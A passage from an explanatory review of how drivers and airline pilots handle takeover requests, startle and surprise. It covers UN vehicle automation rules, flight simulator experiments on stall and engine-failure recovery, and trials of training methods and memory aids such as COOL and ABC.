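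Even so, it is not clear that more spare capacity would have helped these drivers. In terms of data-frame theory, they had the right data but interpreted it using the wrong frame. They assumed that the car was about to avoid the obstacle in its lane, which was reasonable after half an hour of faultless driving.

Signs of their mistake may appear earlier in the drive. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues identified with very high accuracy which drivers crashed by combining three kinds of gaze behaviour, including a slow response to reminders to look at the road. A car with an eye tracker could use such signs to switch off the automation for a driver who has stopped supervising it, but the method would first have to work on drivers who weren't involved in its development.

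### What the rules require

The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to it. When the system reaches a limit, it must issue a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. If the driver does not take over, the car must perform a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, such as stopping. It must wait at least ten seconds before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure.

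Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take back control, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. But a very long time budget can make drivers less alert, as *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* points out in a review of 100 articles.

In Schnebelen's simulator, the car would crash after eight seconds unless the driver acted. During the regulation's ten seconds, however, the system must keep managing the situation while it waits for the driver, and must avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Stopping for an obstacle 244 metres ahead at 110 km/h takes a deceleration of only 1.9 metres per second squared if braking starts at once. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent only when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not be enough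 to avoid the collision. A car that met these requirements should therefore have stopped for the stationary car by itself.

The ten-second minimum wait gives more protection to a driver who does nothing than to one who quickly does the wrong thing. The driver can override the system at any time, so someone who takes the wheel after two seconds and pulls into the left lane loses the remaining eight. Most of the collisions in Schnebelen's experiment seem to have happened this way, and a longer minimum wait would not prevent them unless drivers used the time to look.

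Level 2 cars are covered by a separate regulation, *UN Regulation No 171* on driver control assistance systems, in force since September 2024. Their drivers remain responsible throughout, and an alert may come too late to help. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars drifted out of their lanes in situations beyond the limits of their systems. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. The fastest group average in Zhang's collection was 0.69 seconds, so a driver who waited for either alert would almost certainly have been too late.

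## Airline pilots' rehearsed procedures under surprise

Airline pilots rehearse engine failures, stalls and dangerous winds in simulators throughout their careers, and their airlines prescribe a fixed response to each, whereas few drivers have ever practised taking over from an automated car. If rehearsal can make up for a shortage of attention and working memory, it should help airline pilots.

Pilots' rehearsals are fairly predictable because regulations require standardised scenarios for their checks (Landman, 2018). Several research teams have therefore tested how much of a practised procedure pilots still carry out when they do not know what is coming. In most of their experiments, the wind or an engine caused the emergency, and the automation did not fail. The results are better evidence of how surprise affects practised procedures than of how pilots return to manual control, although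 recovering from a stall does begin with disconnecting the autopilot.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In an experiment published in 2013, Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a realistic simulator. The pilots faced a stall, windshear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off, both in the form they knew from training and in less predictable forms that might occur on a real flight.

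All 18 pilots responded correctly to emergencies presented in the practised form, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the form was unfamiliar, they often struggled or made critical errors. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that they also took longer to respond. Some did not recognise what was happening at all, and responses varied much more from pilot to pilot.

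The perfect score is slightly weaker evidence than it looks because only 18 pilots were tested. If 15% of all 747 pilots would get a practised emergency wrong, a group of 18 would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. Pilots may therefore still fail occasionally when an emergency takes its practised form, but frequent failures are unlikely.

Kinney (2018) criticises the design in a University of Otago master's thesis, *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*. The experimenters told the pilots that nobody was assessing their personal skills, which may have made them try less hard. An accomplice in the other seat acted only when asked, whereas real crews train to solve problems together. It is especially odd for a first officer to have a captain who waits for instructions in an emergency.

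These conditions presumably applied to both forms of each emergency, so they do not easily explain why pilots did worse in one form. But a silent colleague probably does more harm when a pilot is puzzled, because a routine emergency needs little discussion. A full crew may therefore cope better than the experiment suggests.

Landman and colleagues note that Casner's team also did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. An emergency that appears in an unfamiliar form may be harder to interpret, even for a pilot who is expecting trouble. The errors could have come from the surprise, the unfamiliar signs, or both.

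### An unannounced stall

*An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment at the US Federal Aviation Administration that mainly compared ways of simulating a stalled Boeing 737. The researchers also gave each of the 45 airline pilots an unannounced stall, and when asked afterwards, all 45 agreed or strongly agreed that it had surprised them.

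After a briefing on stall recovery, the pilots flew an approach to Reagan National Airport with the autopilot on, believing it was a familiarisation exercise. They expected to abandon the landing at 480 feet and climb away by hand. At 2,100 feet, a tailwind built to 74 knots within five seconds, and the aircraft stalled. The researchers made the wind that strong because pilots would otherwise have noticed the falling airspeed and prevented the stall.

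The briefing covered the same recovery procedure that Landman's pilots used. Pilots first push the nose down until the warning stops, then level the wings and add thrust. The order matters because lowering the nose ends the stall.

Ten of the 45 pilots (22%) met all the criteria for a correct recovery. Nineteen (42%) held the nose down until the warning stopped. Twenty prioritized lowering the nose over levelling the wings, 23 used little or no rudder, and 34 handled the thrust acceptably.

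If these four results had been independent, only about three pilots would have got everything right (0.42 × 0.44 × 0.51 × 0.76 is about 7%). Ten did, so correct steps tended to occur together, as one would expect if some pilots recalled the procedure as a single chunk while others improvised. The scoring may account for part of the pattern, though, because a pilot who lowers the nose firmly and early has less rolling to correct.

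All 45 pilots recovered from the stall, some only barely. One who followed the procedure lost 610 feet and banked less than 15 degrees. Another applied full thrust, raised the nose, rolled to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet. The wind had struck at about 1,950 feet above the ground, so he had roughly 250 feet left.

Earlier training, as well as surprise, could have caused the errors. The procedure was new and replaced one that had taught pilots to add thrust and lose as little height as possible. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that training still had to undo years of practising the wrong recovery. Some of the pilots may have carried out the old procedure, which they had rehearsed well.

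The pilots also practised announced stalls, and Kinney reports that only 73% got both types right on their first attempt. The gap between this figure and the 22% under surprise suggests that surprise greatly impaired performance, but the comparison is not fair because the announced stalls developed gradually and a tone signalled when to begin recovering.

### The same stall with and without warning

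Landman and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in their stall experiment, in which they misled 20 airline pilots into expecting an exercise on sensory illusions. Each pilot also met the same stall after the experimenters warned that something would stall the aircraft as it crossed a landmark. Some pilots met the surprise stall first, and others met the announced one first.

By then, the pilots had heard a 20-minute briefing and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. They repeated the last stall until they could push the nose down quickly and firmly enough to avoid setting off the stick shaker. This gave them more recent practice than Schroeder's pilots seem to have had before their surprise.

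| | Expecting the stall | Surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first control response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pitching down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |
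| Average anxiety rating (0 to 10) | 3.3 | 4.1 |

No pilot met more of the four criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall. Airspeed was falling by about 15 knots per second, so a pilot who responded after 2.0 seconds had lost about 30 knots, and one who responded after 4.1 seconds had lost about 62.

The fall from 16 to 6 in the number of pilots who began by pitching down needs careful interpretation, because a pilot could fail this criterion without pulling the nose up. One pushed the control column fully forward about six seconds after the wind began, but at the same time turned the wheel hard to stop the aircraft rolling. He failed because the procedure calls for lowering the nose before levelling the wings.

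The surprised pilots were also looking down to rate their motion sickness when the stall began, so part of their delay was the time it took to look up. The distraction could have affected the order of their actions too. One wing stalled before the other, so a pilot who looked up late may have found the aircraft already rolling and been more tempted to correct the roll first.

Kinney argues that the distraction is as likely as the surprise to have caused the errors. That seems too strong, since the pilots' remarks suggest that their expectations also played a part. One said he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and had to switch. Others said the apparent start of a new phase had taken them out of "performance mode". Still, the experiment cannot show how much distraction and surprise each contributed to the errors. Giving pilots the same distraction before the expected stall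 would have separated the two effects.

The distinction between reframing and looking up may matter less in a real cockpit. The pilots called the distraction very realistic, and emergencies can begin while a pilot is looking at the wrong instrument. The distinction matters more for theory, because only reframing takes working memory.

Stress is a less likely explanation for the errors. The rise in anxiety was not statistically significant, and heart rate went up by about 14 beats per minute in both conditions. But surprise ratings rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, and startle ratings from 1.2 to 4.3. With only 20 pilots, the study could have missed a modest effect of anxiety. A simulator also cannot produce the fear of a real stall, so the result does not show that stress would be harmless in flight.

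All the pilots recovered without approaching a critical safety limit, and recovery took about 22 seconds in either condition once they had started. Even with a warning, only half kept the nose down as they should have. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots were not fully proficient and that full proficiency might make the procedure resistant to surprise.

The experiment also compared two extremes, pilots who knew in advance that the aircraft would stall at a particular landmark and pilots who had been deliberately misled about it. In ordinary flying, pilots rarely get such warning and nobody deliberately misleads them. A pilot on a quiet flight who expects nothing in particular would probably perform somewhere between the two groups.

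### Loud noises and failed engines

Martin and colleagues focused on startle in *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (2016). Eighteen pilots flew two approaches by hand in a Boeing 737 simulator. They could not see the runway in the poor weather, so at a set height they had to break off and climb away, a standard manoeuvre called a missed approach. On the first approach, a cargo fire bell rang just before they reached that height, followed by a loud bang.

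About a third of the pilots did markedly worse after the bang. Some began the climb late, and others continued an unstable approach. The rest were only slightly affected and recovered quickly. Neither age nor flying hours predicted who would do badly.

A third of the 18 pilots is only six people, and the experiment has other weaknesses. Martin's team took no bodily measurements to show that the noise startled anyone. Kinney suggests that a fire bell without a fire may have distracted or confused the pilots instead. The noise always came on the first approach, so pilots may have flown the second better because they had just practised it.

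Laboratory work makes the result plausible. In studies that Diarra and colleagues review, people's simple reactions recovered within one to three seconds of a sudden noise, but they handled information less well for 30 to 60 seconds. A pilot who hears a bang just before the decision height may have steady hands again in time for the climb but still be slow to decide to make it.

Airliners have two pilots, and one may recover sooner than the other. Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, tested 40 crews, each with a captain and a first officer, in an emergency at low or high altitude. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, some crews first had a briefing and an hour of simulator practice, so the experiment was mainly a test of training.

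Kinney tested whether an unexpected emergency can startle general aviation pilots without any loud noise or distraction, using a stall and an engine failure. Diarra and colleagues summarise the engine-failure results, which Kinney published with David O'Hare. Ten of the 22 pilots (45.5%) crashed or tried to land on water when the failure was unexpected, but none crashed when it was expected. Their heart rates also rose more and their pupils widened more in the unexpected failure, as they would after a startle.

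These general aviation pilots did far worse than the airline pilots in the stall experiments, perhaps partly because they do not go through the same rigorous training and regular checks. The task also differed, because a stall has one correct response, whereas a pilot who has lost an engine may have to choose where to land, which cannot be specified in advance in a rehearsed procedure.

In Kinney's experiments, pilots with racing hearts, a sign of higher arousal, were no more likely to perform poorly than the others. This fits Landman's experiment, in which anxiety played a weak role.

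### Typical and untypical emergencies

*Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge* (Clewley and Nixon, 2020) proposes an explanation for Casner's finding that pilots can fail to recognise an emergency they know well. It draws on research into how people sort things into categories. People recognise and learn typical members of a category more easily than atypical ones. Most people, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

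Clewley and Nixon suggest that a pilot may know the textbook stall or fuel leak very well but be slow to recognise an atypical version, with some of the usual signs missing or out of order. In terms of data-frame theory, the pilot has a suitable frame, but the data do not trigger it.

118 pilots at a European short-haul airline rated written descriptions of events from 1 (not at all typical) to 9 (very typical). Among fuel problems, a minor imbalance between the tanks averaged 6.47, a steady fall in the fuel predicted on arrival 4.52, and a fuel leak 1.85. Ratings varied much less for unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land outside the safety limits. Approaching too fast averaged 5.76, descending too steeply 4.91, and having the engines at idle 4.74.

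The fuel ratings show how a pilot could mistake an untypical event for a typical one. A leak from one side leaves less fuel in that tank than in the other, so it looks like a fuel imbalance. A pilot who thinks of the familiar problem first may start to balance the tanks, which can feed more fuel towards the leak.

Pilots also learn about different emergencies from different sources. When asked for their main source of knowledge about fuel problems, 46% named the simulator and only 6% named everyday flying. For unstable approaches, 18% named the simulator and 59% named everyday flying. Simulator sessions can include rare events, but a pilot may see only one simple version of each. Everyday flying gives pilots more experience, but mostly of ordinary approaches.

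The theory fits what happened to Casner's pilots, who handled the training version of each emergency perfectly and struggled with other versions. But Clewley and Nixon measured opinions about written descriptions, and did not test whether pilots recognise the low-rated events more slowly or handle them worse. A fuel leak may also have scored low just because leaks are rare, and people can recognise some rare things at once. A direct test would time how long pilots take to name a fault from changing instrument readings, using typical and untypical versions of the same fault.

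### Recognising the event and carrying out the response

Typicality can explain why some pilots in the experiments never started the right procedure, but not why others recognised the emergency and still carried out the response badly.

The clearest case of a pilot who knew what to do but failed to do it comes from Schroeder's experiment, in which the man who lost 1,700 feet kept saying "get the nose down, get the nose down." Afterwards he said he had known what was needed and could not explain why he had been unable to make himself do it.

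The pilot had recognised the stall and recalled the main step of the new procedure, so more time to diagnose the problem would not have helped him. He applied full thrust and held the nose up, which resembles the old procedure. In Rasmussen's terms, a skill-based habit may have overridden the rule he was reciting. The European aviation regulator, EASA, similarly warns in its work on startle and surprise that pilots can discard well-learned procedures for the first thing that comes to mind.

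Landman's surprised pilots also seem to have recognised the stall fairly quickly, yet they left out steps in their response or took them in the wrong order. When asked whether they had immediately known how to respond, they reported only slightly more confusion than when they expected the stall (3.5 against 2.8 out of 10), and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. But they answered after both stalls, and hindsight may have made the event seem clearer than it was.

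Kinney's eye-tracking data suggest that the type of emergency affects how pilots direct their attention. During the unexpected engine failure, pilots concentrated on too few sources of information, which can happen to someone who knows there is an emergency. During the unexpected stall, their gaze suggested that they had not recognised it. Pilots facing the engine failure would need to look more widely, while those facing the stall would need to learn what one looks like when nobody has announced it.

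Experience may change the kind of mistake pilots make. Kinney describes a study by McKinney and Davis, in which experienced pilots rated the decisions described in US Air Force accident reports. Some of the emergencies were entirely practised, while others involved a practised malfunction in a new situation. When the situation was new, less experienced pilots tended to misjudge it, and more experienced ones tended to choose the wrong action. Accident reports leave out the pilots who coped, so they can show what kinds of mistakes pilots make but not how often.

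### What rehearsal protects

Rehearsal helped pilots recover from a stall more reliably than it helped them follow the prescribed steps. All 65 pilots in Schroeder's and Landman's experiments recovered, though most departed from those steps when surprised. Their imperfect recoveries succeeded because they had enough altitude. If the tailwind in Schroeder's experiment had struck at 1,500 feet above the ground, the pilot who lost 1,700 feet would have crashed.

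A practised response should also save mental capacity, much of which is taken up by handling an emergency. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 26 pilots listened to spoken numbers while flying and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. After an engine failure, they responded 257 milliseconds more slowly than during a normal take-off, even allowing for how startled and surprised they were. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower. Going from the lowest to the highest startle rating would add about 196 milliseconds to their response time (four points at 49 milliseconds each).

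The demands of flying the aircraft also outlasted the initial shock. Pilots' responses recovered quickly after a lightning strike or a blank display, which required no special action. After an engine failure, a jammed flap or shifting cargo, which they had to counteract with the controls, their responses remained slower for all 28 seconds of the test. A pilot who can control the aircraft with little thought should have more attention left to work out what has gone wrong.

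Chen and colleagues found that pilots with more flying hours slowed down less on the number task (a correlation of about −0.6), but in the experiments by Casner and Martin, experience did not predict how well pilots coped. Both results can be true, since experience may leave a pilot with more spare capacity without ensuring that they recognise an unfamiliar event or decide quickly after a loud bang. Older pilots also slowed down less on the number task, so the correlation does not prove that experience caused the advantage.

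McKinney and Davis similarly found that pilots with more flying hours handled fully practised emergencies better, but that this advantage disappeared when part of the situation was new. In an earlier study by McKinney, which Kinney also cites, flight leaders with more than 500 hours were worse at diagnosing unusual malfunctions than those with fewer, possibly because experienced pilots settle on a familiar explanation sooner and lose time when it is wrong.

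The benefit of rehearsal also fades. Landman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ledegang and Groen in which pilots had substantial difficulty recovering from a stall without first refreshing their memory of the procedure. Pilots in the other stall experiments had a briefing the same day, and those in Landman's experiment had practised minutes earlier. An airline pilot who last practised stall recovery months ago would be just as surprised by a real stall and would remember the procedure less well.

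## Trials of training for surprise

Airlines cannot rehearse every emergency, and pilots often lose part of a practised response when the emergency surprises them. Researchers have therefore tested training that makes pilots work out for themselves what has gone wrong, and short routines to follow after any shock or surprise.

### Practising without knowing what will fail

In 2018 Landman's team in the Netherlands tested varied, unannounced practice on 20 airline pilots. The simulator behaved like a light aircraft with two propellers, a type the pilots hardly knew. When one engine loses power, the other turns the nose and rolls the aircraft to one side. The pilot can hold it straight with the rudder and the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that control roll, but these become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots they can no longer counteract a working engine at full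 power, so the pilot has to reduce that engine's power or fly faster.

All the pilots made 14 practice runs with engine and rudder failures, about half an hour of flying. Ten of them did all the runs of one kind together, often with exactly the same failure, and knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond. For the other ten, the experimenters mixed the kinds of failure and varied details such as the timing and the side affected. These pilots were told beforehand only that something would go wrong, and got the explanation after the first run of each pair.

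The test took place at a new airport with a shorter runway. During take-off the right engine slowly lost most of its thrust, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effect. The pilots had practised similar faults separately but never together, and nobody had taught them how to land with both.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
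| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with helpful uneven throttle | 46% | 18% |
| Average time to name the engine fault | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Average time to name the rudder fault | 10.9 seconds | 24.1 seconds |

If the two kinds of practice were equally good, a gap in landings this large would arise by chance in about one experiment in 180. The size of the benefit is much less certain because each group had only ten pilots. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 87 percentage points.

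The varied group did better mainly because they knew what to do about the fault. They named the engine failure no sooner than the predictable group. They seemed quicker to name the rudder fault, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named it at all, and chance could explain the difference. The groups differed more clearly in their throttle settings. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they could no longer stop the aircraft rolling, which made the roll worse.

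The varied group had taken longer to name the faults during practice, so an instructor who judged the two methods by performance in practice would probably have chosen the less effective one. A pilot who knows that the right engine is about to fail can prepare the response and skip the diagnosis, whereas an unwarned pilot has to work out the cause from the symptoms, as in a real emergency. Varying the side and timing of the failure also makes it harder to learn a fixed set of movements and easier to learn how speed, power and control are related. Mixing the failures keeps pilots from assuming that the last solution will work again. The experiment changed all of these together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

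Varied practice does not seem to have made the pilots better at handling surprises in general. Before the main test, both groups dealt with an unrelated fault, an airspeed indicator whose reading gradually fell. The varied group identified it after 118 seconds on average and the predictable group after 136, a difference that chance could easily explain, and both were about equally surprised. With only nine usable times in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the simplest explanation is that the varied group had learned more about uneven thrust. If so, varied practice prepares pilots for new emergencies that work on a principle they have practised, and airlines still have to decide which principles to teach.

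### Letting a stall develop

Unannounced practice can leave out the useful experience of watching an emergency build up. In stall training, for example, pilots should recover at the first warning, but a pilot who always does so never experiences the later signs. Some instructors worry that letting pilots fly on through the warnings teaches them to ignore alarms.

Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, compared two ways of training 40 airline pilots. Twenty reduced the thrust themselves and watched the warnings appear one after another before recovering. The other 20 began each exercise in a paused simulator, with the aircraft already at the warning or in the stall, and recovered as soon as the simulation started. Both groups did 12 exercises. They then took a test in which a gust stalled the aircraft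 while the pilot was looking away to change an autopilot setting.

The pilots who had watched stalls develop began to push the nose down after 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for the others, so the trial does not support the worry about ignored alarms.

They did push less forcefully. A harder push makes the pilot feel lighter, which shows up as a lower g value, with 1 g being normal weight. Their lowest value averaged 0.50 g, compared with 0.39 g in the group trained to recover at once. They also rated their time pressure higher, at 66 out of 100 against 53.

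The gentler push may mean that these pilots understood the stall sooner and recovered more smoothly, or that they hesitated because they had not practised an abrupt response. The higher time pressure fits hesitation slightly better, since a pilot who is slow to push firmly may feel that time is running out.

The pilots also had to say whether each of six situations was a stall, with the airspeed display covered. The typical pilot who had watched stalls develop got all six right, and the typical pilot in the immediate group got five. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). It came mostly from one situation, in which the aircraft shook because it was flying too fast. Four pilots in the immediate group mistook this for a stall, but none of those who had watched stalls develop did.

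Landman and colleagues call the study explorative because they tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests. The differences in force and time pressure would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the six measures they compared between the groups across the two stall tests. Their advice to combine both kinds of exercise is sensible mainly because pilots practise different skills in each. Watching a stall develop should help a pilot recognise one, and taking over a stalled aircraft gives practice in responding at once.

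### Memory aids for the first moments

Training with particular failures can't cover a fault that nobody has thought of. A memory aid for startle and surprise is meant to work whatever the fault, unlike the crisis checklists in operating theatres, which are written for particular emergencies. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested one called COOL:

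- **Calm down:** breathe deeply, sit up straight, and relax the shoulders and hands
- **Observe:** call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing, before trying to explain it
- **Outline:** work out what the problem is, or at least how the aircraft is misbehaving
- **Lead:** make a plan and carry it out

Twelve airline pilots learned and practised COOL, and twelve others practised the same flights without it. The experimenters told the first group that flying the aircraft always came before using COOL. Each pilot then flew alone through four emergencies: a stuck wing flap, cargo that slid towards the tail, a bird strike that set off a false stall warning, and an unreliable airspeed indicator.

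Pilots with the aid met 60% of the criteria for good decisions on average, compared with 34% in the other group. For instance, more of them gave themselves a longer final approach when they could not trust their airspeed (seven against four), and more avoided extending the flaps fully when one was stuck (eight against five).

Pilots with the aid responded worse at first, meeting 55% of the criteria against 78% for pilots without it. When the flap stuck, all twelve pilots without the aid kept the aircraft from banking too steeply, but only eight of the twelve with it did. When the cargo slid back and the nose pitched up, at least five pilots began calling out instrument readings before they had brought the nose down. The evidence doesn't show that the aid caused every slow response. Sound recordings from the stuck-flap emergency survive for two of the four pilots who banked too far, and neither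 pilot started calling out readings before recovering.

The aid did not improve diagnosis. Both groups met exactly half of those criteria, and none of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved. They could still make good decisions, because a pilot who knows only that the nose tends to rise can choose to extend the flaps early, at a safe height. Finding the cause may matter more in other emergencies. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in Gillen's high-altitude emergency, identifying the problem was the most important factor in whether crews succeeded.

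COOL may also have used some of the working memory it was supposed to free. Its second step alone includes five readings (pitch, speed, bank, height and vertical speed), more than most people can hold in mind at once. Calling them out reduces the need to remember them, but pilots must still keep track of the steps while flying. Pilots who used COOL reported somewhat more mental effort and anxiety, though chance could explain both differences. Some also found it too elaborate for a real shock.

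Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023), in *Easy as ABC*, tried a shorter version: Aviate (get the flight path under control), Breathe, Check. In the stuck-flap and sliding-cargo emergencies, thirteen pilots used it and twelve did not. The groups did not differ significantly in effort, stress or choice of flaps for landing.

Pilots rated ABC more useful than an earlier group rated COOL in the cargo emergency (7.0 against 5.2 out of 10), but not in the flap emergency. The earlier group used a five-point scale, so the comparison depends partly on how the researchers converted the ratings. In Piras's thesis, *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, pilots also used ABC more often than COOL after sudden upsets. The researchers put "Aviate" first mainly to prevent the slow responses seen with COOL, but the paper doesn't report how quickly pilots regained control, so it doesn't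 show whether the change worked.

### The European regulator's study

EASA commissioned a larger study from NLR, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which worked with the airline KLM. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) describes a three-step technique named after KLM's existing drill for recovering an aircraft from an upset. In "unload", pilots press their backs into the seat, breathe deeply, relax their muscles and ask how their colleague is. In "roll", they call out what they see, hear, feel and smell without interpreting it. "Power" covers the decisions that follow. Pilots should use the technique after any startle or surprise unless their own safety or the flight path needs immediate action.

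Forty-four KLM pilots took an hour and a half of classroom training and then practised in a Boeing 737 or 747 simulator. The researchers could compare 19 of them before and after the whole course. Eight of the 19 collected information properly in an emergency before the course, and 16 did afterwards. The number who checked on their colleague rose from 4 to 13, while the number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15.

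These gains show that pilots learned the technique, but not that it helped them handle emergencies better. "Collecting information" meant calling out observations before interpreting them, as the course had taught. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and pilots faced different emergencies before and after training. The first was an electronic failure that blanked a pilot's main screens, and the last was a lightning strike that froze the panel for directing the autopilot.

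Some of the habits weakened within the session. About 70% of the pilots breathed deeply in the test after the classroom lesson, but only half did so in the last test. Two months later, 18 of the pilots answered a questionnaire. Half had since been startled or surprised in flight, but only one of them had used the technique to control the reaction. Seven had found it calming in other situations.

NLR recommended combining classroom lessons with coaching in the simulator, training all crews rather than a few volunteers, introducing the technique in initial pilot training, and repeating it in regular refresher sessions. EASA did not formally endorse the study's views, but its January 2026 post *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* directs operators to the study.

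### Whether pilots use the aids in flight

Pilots may use a memory aid in an experiment because they know the experimenters are testing it. In the COOL trial, they went through all four steps in about 90% of the emergencies. In Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019), *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, 38 pilots learned another method from a video during their airline's regular training, and only seven applied it. The method and the emergency also differed between the two studies, so the video may not be the only reason fewer pilots used it.

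The evidence from real flights comes from pilots' own accounts. In 2017, a large European airline introduced a version of NLR's technique called the reset method. Pilots announce a reset, press back into the seat, breathe, tense and relax their muscles, and check on their colleague. For *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten of the airline's pilots, who all liked the method. One crew who used it noticed a warning light they had missed before. But the pilots often skipped steps, particularly the muscle exercise, and several described a strong urge to act first.

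The interviewees saw little use for the method after an automation surprise. One thought that in most such cases pilots are fully aware of what is happening but had expected something else. If so, they need information about what the system is doing more than they need to calm down. Another pilot pointed out that it can be hard to notice one's own surprise, and a person who doesn't realise they have misunderstood the automation has no reason to start a reset.

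Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, then surveyed 239 pilots at the airline. Of the 217 who had been startled or surprised in flight, 85 (39%) had used the method. Some of these events happened before the airline introduced the method, so this figure understates how often pilots use it when they can. The share rises to 53% without the 56 pilots who said they had been unfamiliar with it.

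Those who used it mostly chose two of the five steps, checking on their colleague (71%) and breathing deeply (68%). They felt less stressed, and most thought it had helped. However, between 4% and 14%, depending on the aspect, reported a negative effect, such as on their decisions or their awareness of the situation.

All the pilots also rated the method for eight imagined emergencies. They thought it most useful after a lightning strike or a failure with no clear cause, and hardest to apply in an upset. Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox", in which the method is hardest to use when a pilot most needs it. That is plausible, but pilots in an upset may also be right to put the method off, because the COOL trial suggests that pausing before regaining control can make things worse. The paradox applies better to the minute after the recovery, when the aircraft is stable but the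 pilot still feels an urge to hurry.

Only about 7% of the airline's pilots answered the survey, and instructors were overrepresented. Pilots who liked the method may have been more willing to reply. The answers also don't show how the same pilots would have managed without it.

### From the simulator to the accident record

Trials with 10 to 20 pilots per group can reliably detect only large effects. If a memory aid raised the share of pilots making a good decision from 50% to 75%, a trial with 12 pilots per group would have at best about a one in four chance of detecting this worthwhile improvement. An 80% chance would require about 58 pilots per group. The lack of a significant effect in the ABC trial is therefore weak evidence that the aid does not work.

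The tests also came soon after training, usually in the same session, so nobody knows how much of the advantage from varied practice would remain months later. The results of NLR's questionnaire are discouraging for teaching a memory aid in a single lesson, though they are based on only 18 replies.

A real emergency may be more stressful than any simulator, which could make a calming routine more valuable or harder to remember. In several of the trials, pilots also flew a light aircraft alone, without the colleague airline pilots rely on. Landman co-wrote nearly all of these studies, and the field would benefit if independent teams repeated them.

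Varied and unannounced practice has the best support of the methods tested, because it led to more safe landings rather than more use of a technique. However, the trial was small, and the failures were in the aircraft. None of the trials tested whether varied practice helps a supervisor whose automation has silently stopped working.

Accident rates are unlikely to show whether this training is worthwhile. NLR estimated that developing its technique and training everyone would cost an airline with 3,000 pilots about €7.4 million, and about €0.7 million a year afterwards. To estimate the benefit, it assumed that about 1% of fatal accidents involve startle or surprise, the same share as in a count of events in US safety databases. The true share could be much higher, because most events in such databases are minor.

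Even so, the relevant accidents are rare. European airlines have fewer than five accidents of any kind per million departures, so if 1% of these were relevant, there would be at most one in 20 million departures. An airline with 300,000 flights a year would expect one such accident in about 67 years, which is too few to show whether its training worked.

A large airline could get a useful answer sooner by training its crews in random order over a year or two. Some months after the first crews' training, it could give every crew the same unannounced emergency during a routine simulator check and compare those who had taken the course with those still waiting.

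## Rehearsed procedures in nuclear control rooms and operating theatres

An organisation can write down its emergency procedures instead of relying on people to remember them. Pilots learn some responses by heart because they may have only seconds to act, but nuclear operators and surgical teams often have minutes, which is enough time to find and read the right page. They also work in larger teams. In a nuclear control room with four or five people, one reads the procedure and directs the others, who check instruments and work the controls. These settings therefore show how much a written procedure helps when nobody has to memorise it.

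Surgical crises don't involve failed automation, and the faults in the nuclear experiments were in valves and pipes. But nuclear operators do supervise automation, since they have to check that the automatic safety systems have worked and deal with any remaining problems.

### Treating symptoms before diagnosing the accident

Nuclear plants used to have a separate emergency procedure for each accident that engineers had analysed, so operators had to identify the accident before they knew which procedure to follow. No written procedure fitted the accident at Three Mile Island. Afterwards, D. G. Eisenhut of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent plant owners new requirements, including upgraded emergency procedures.

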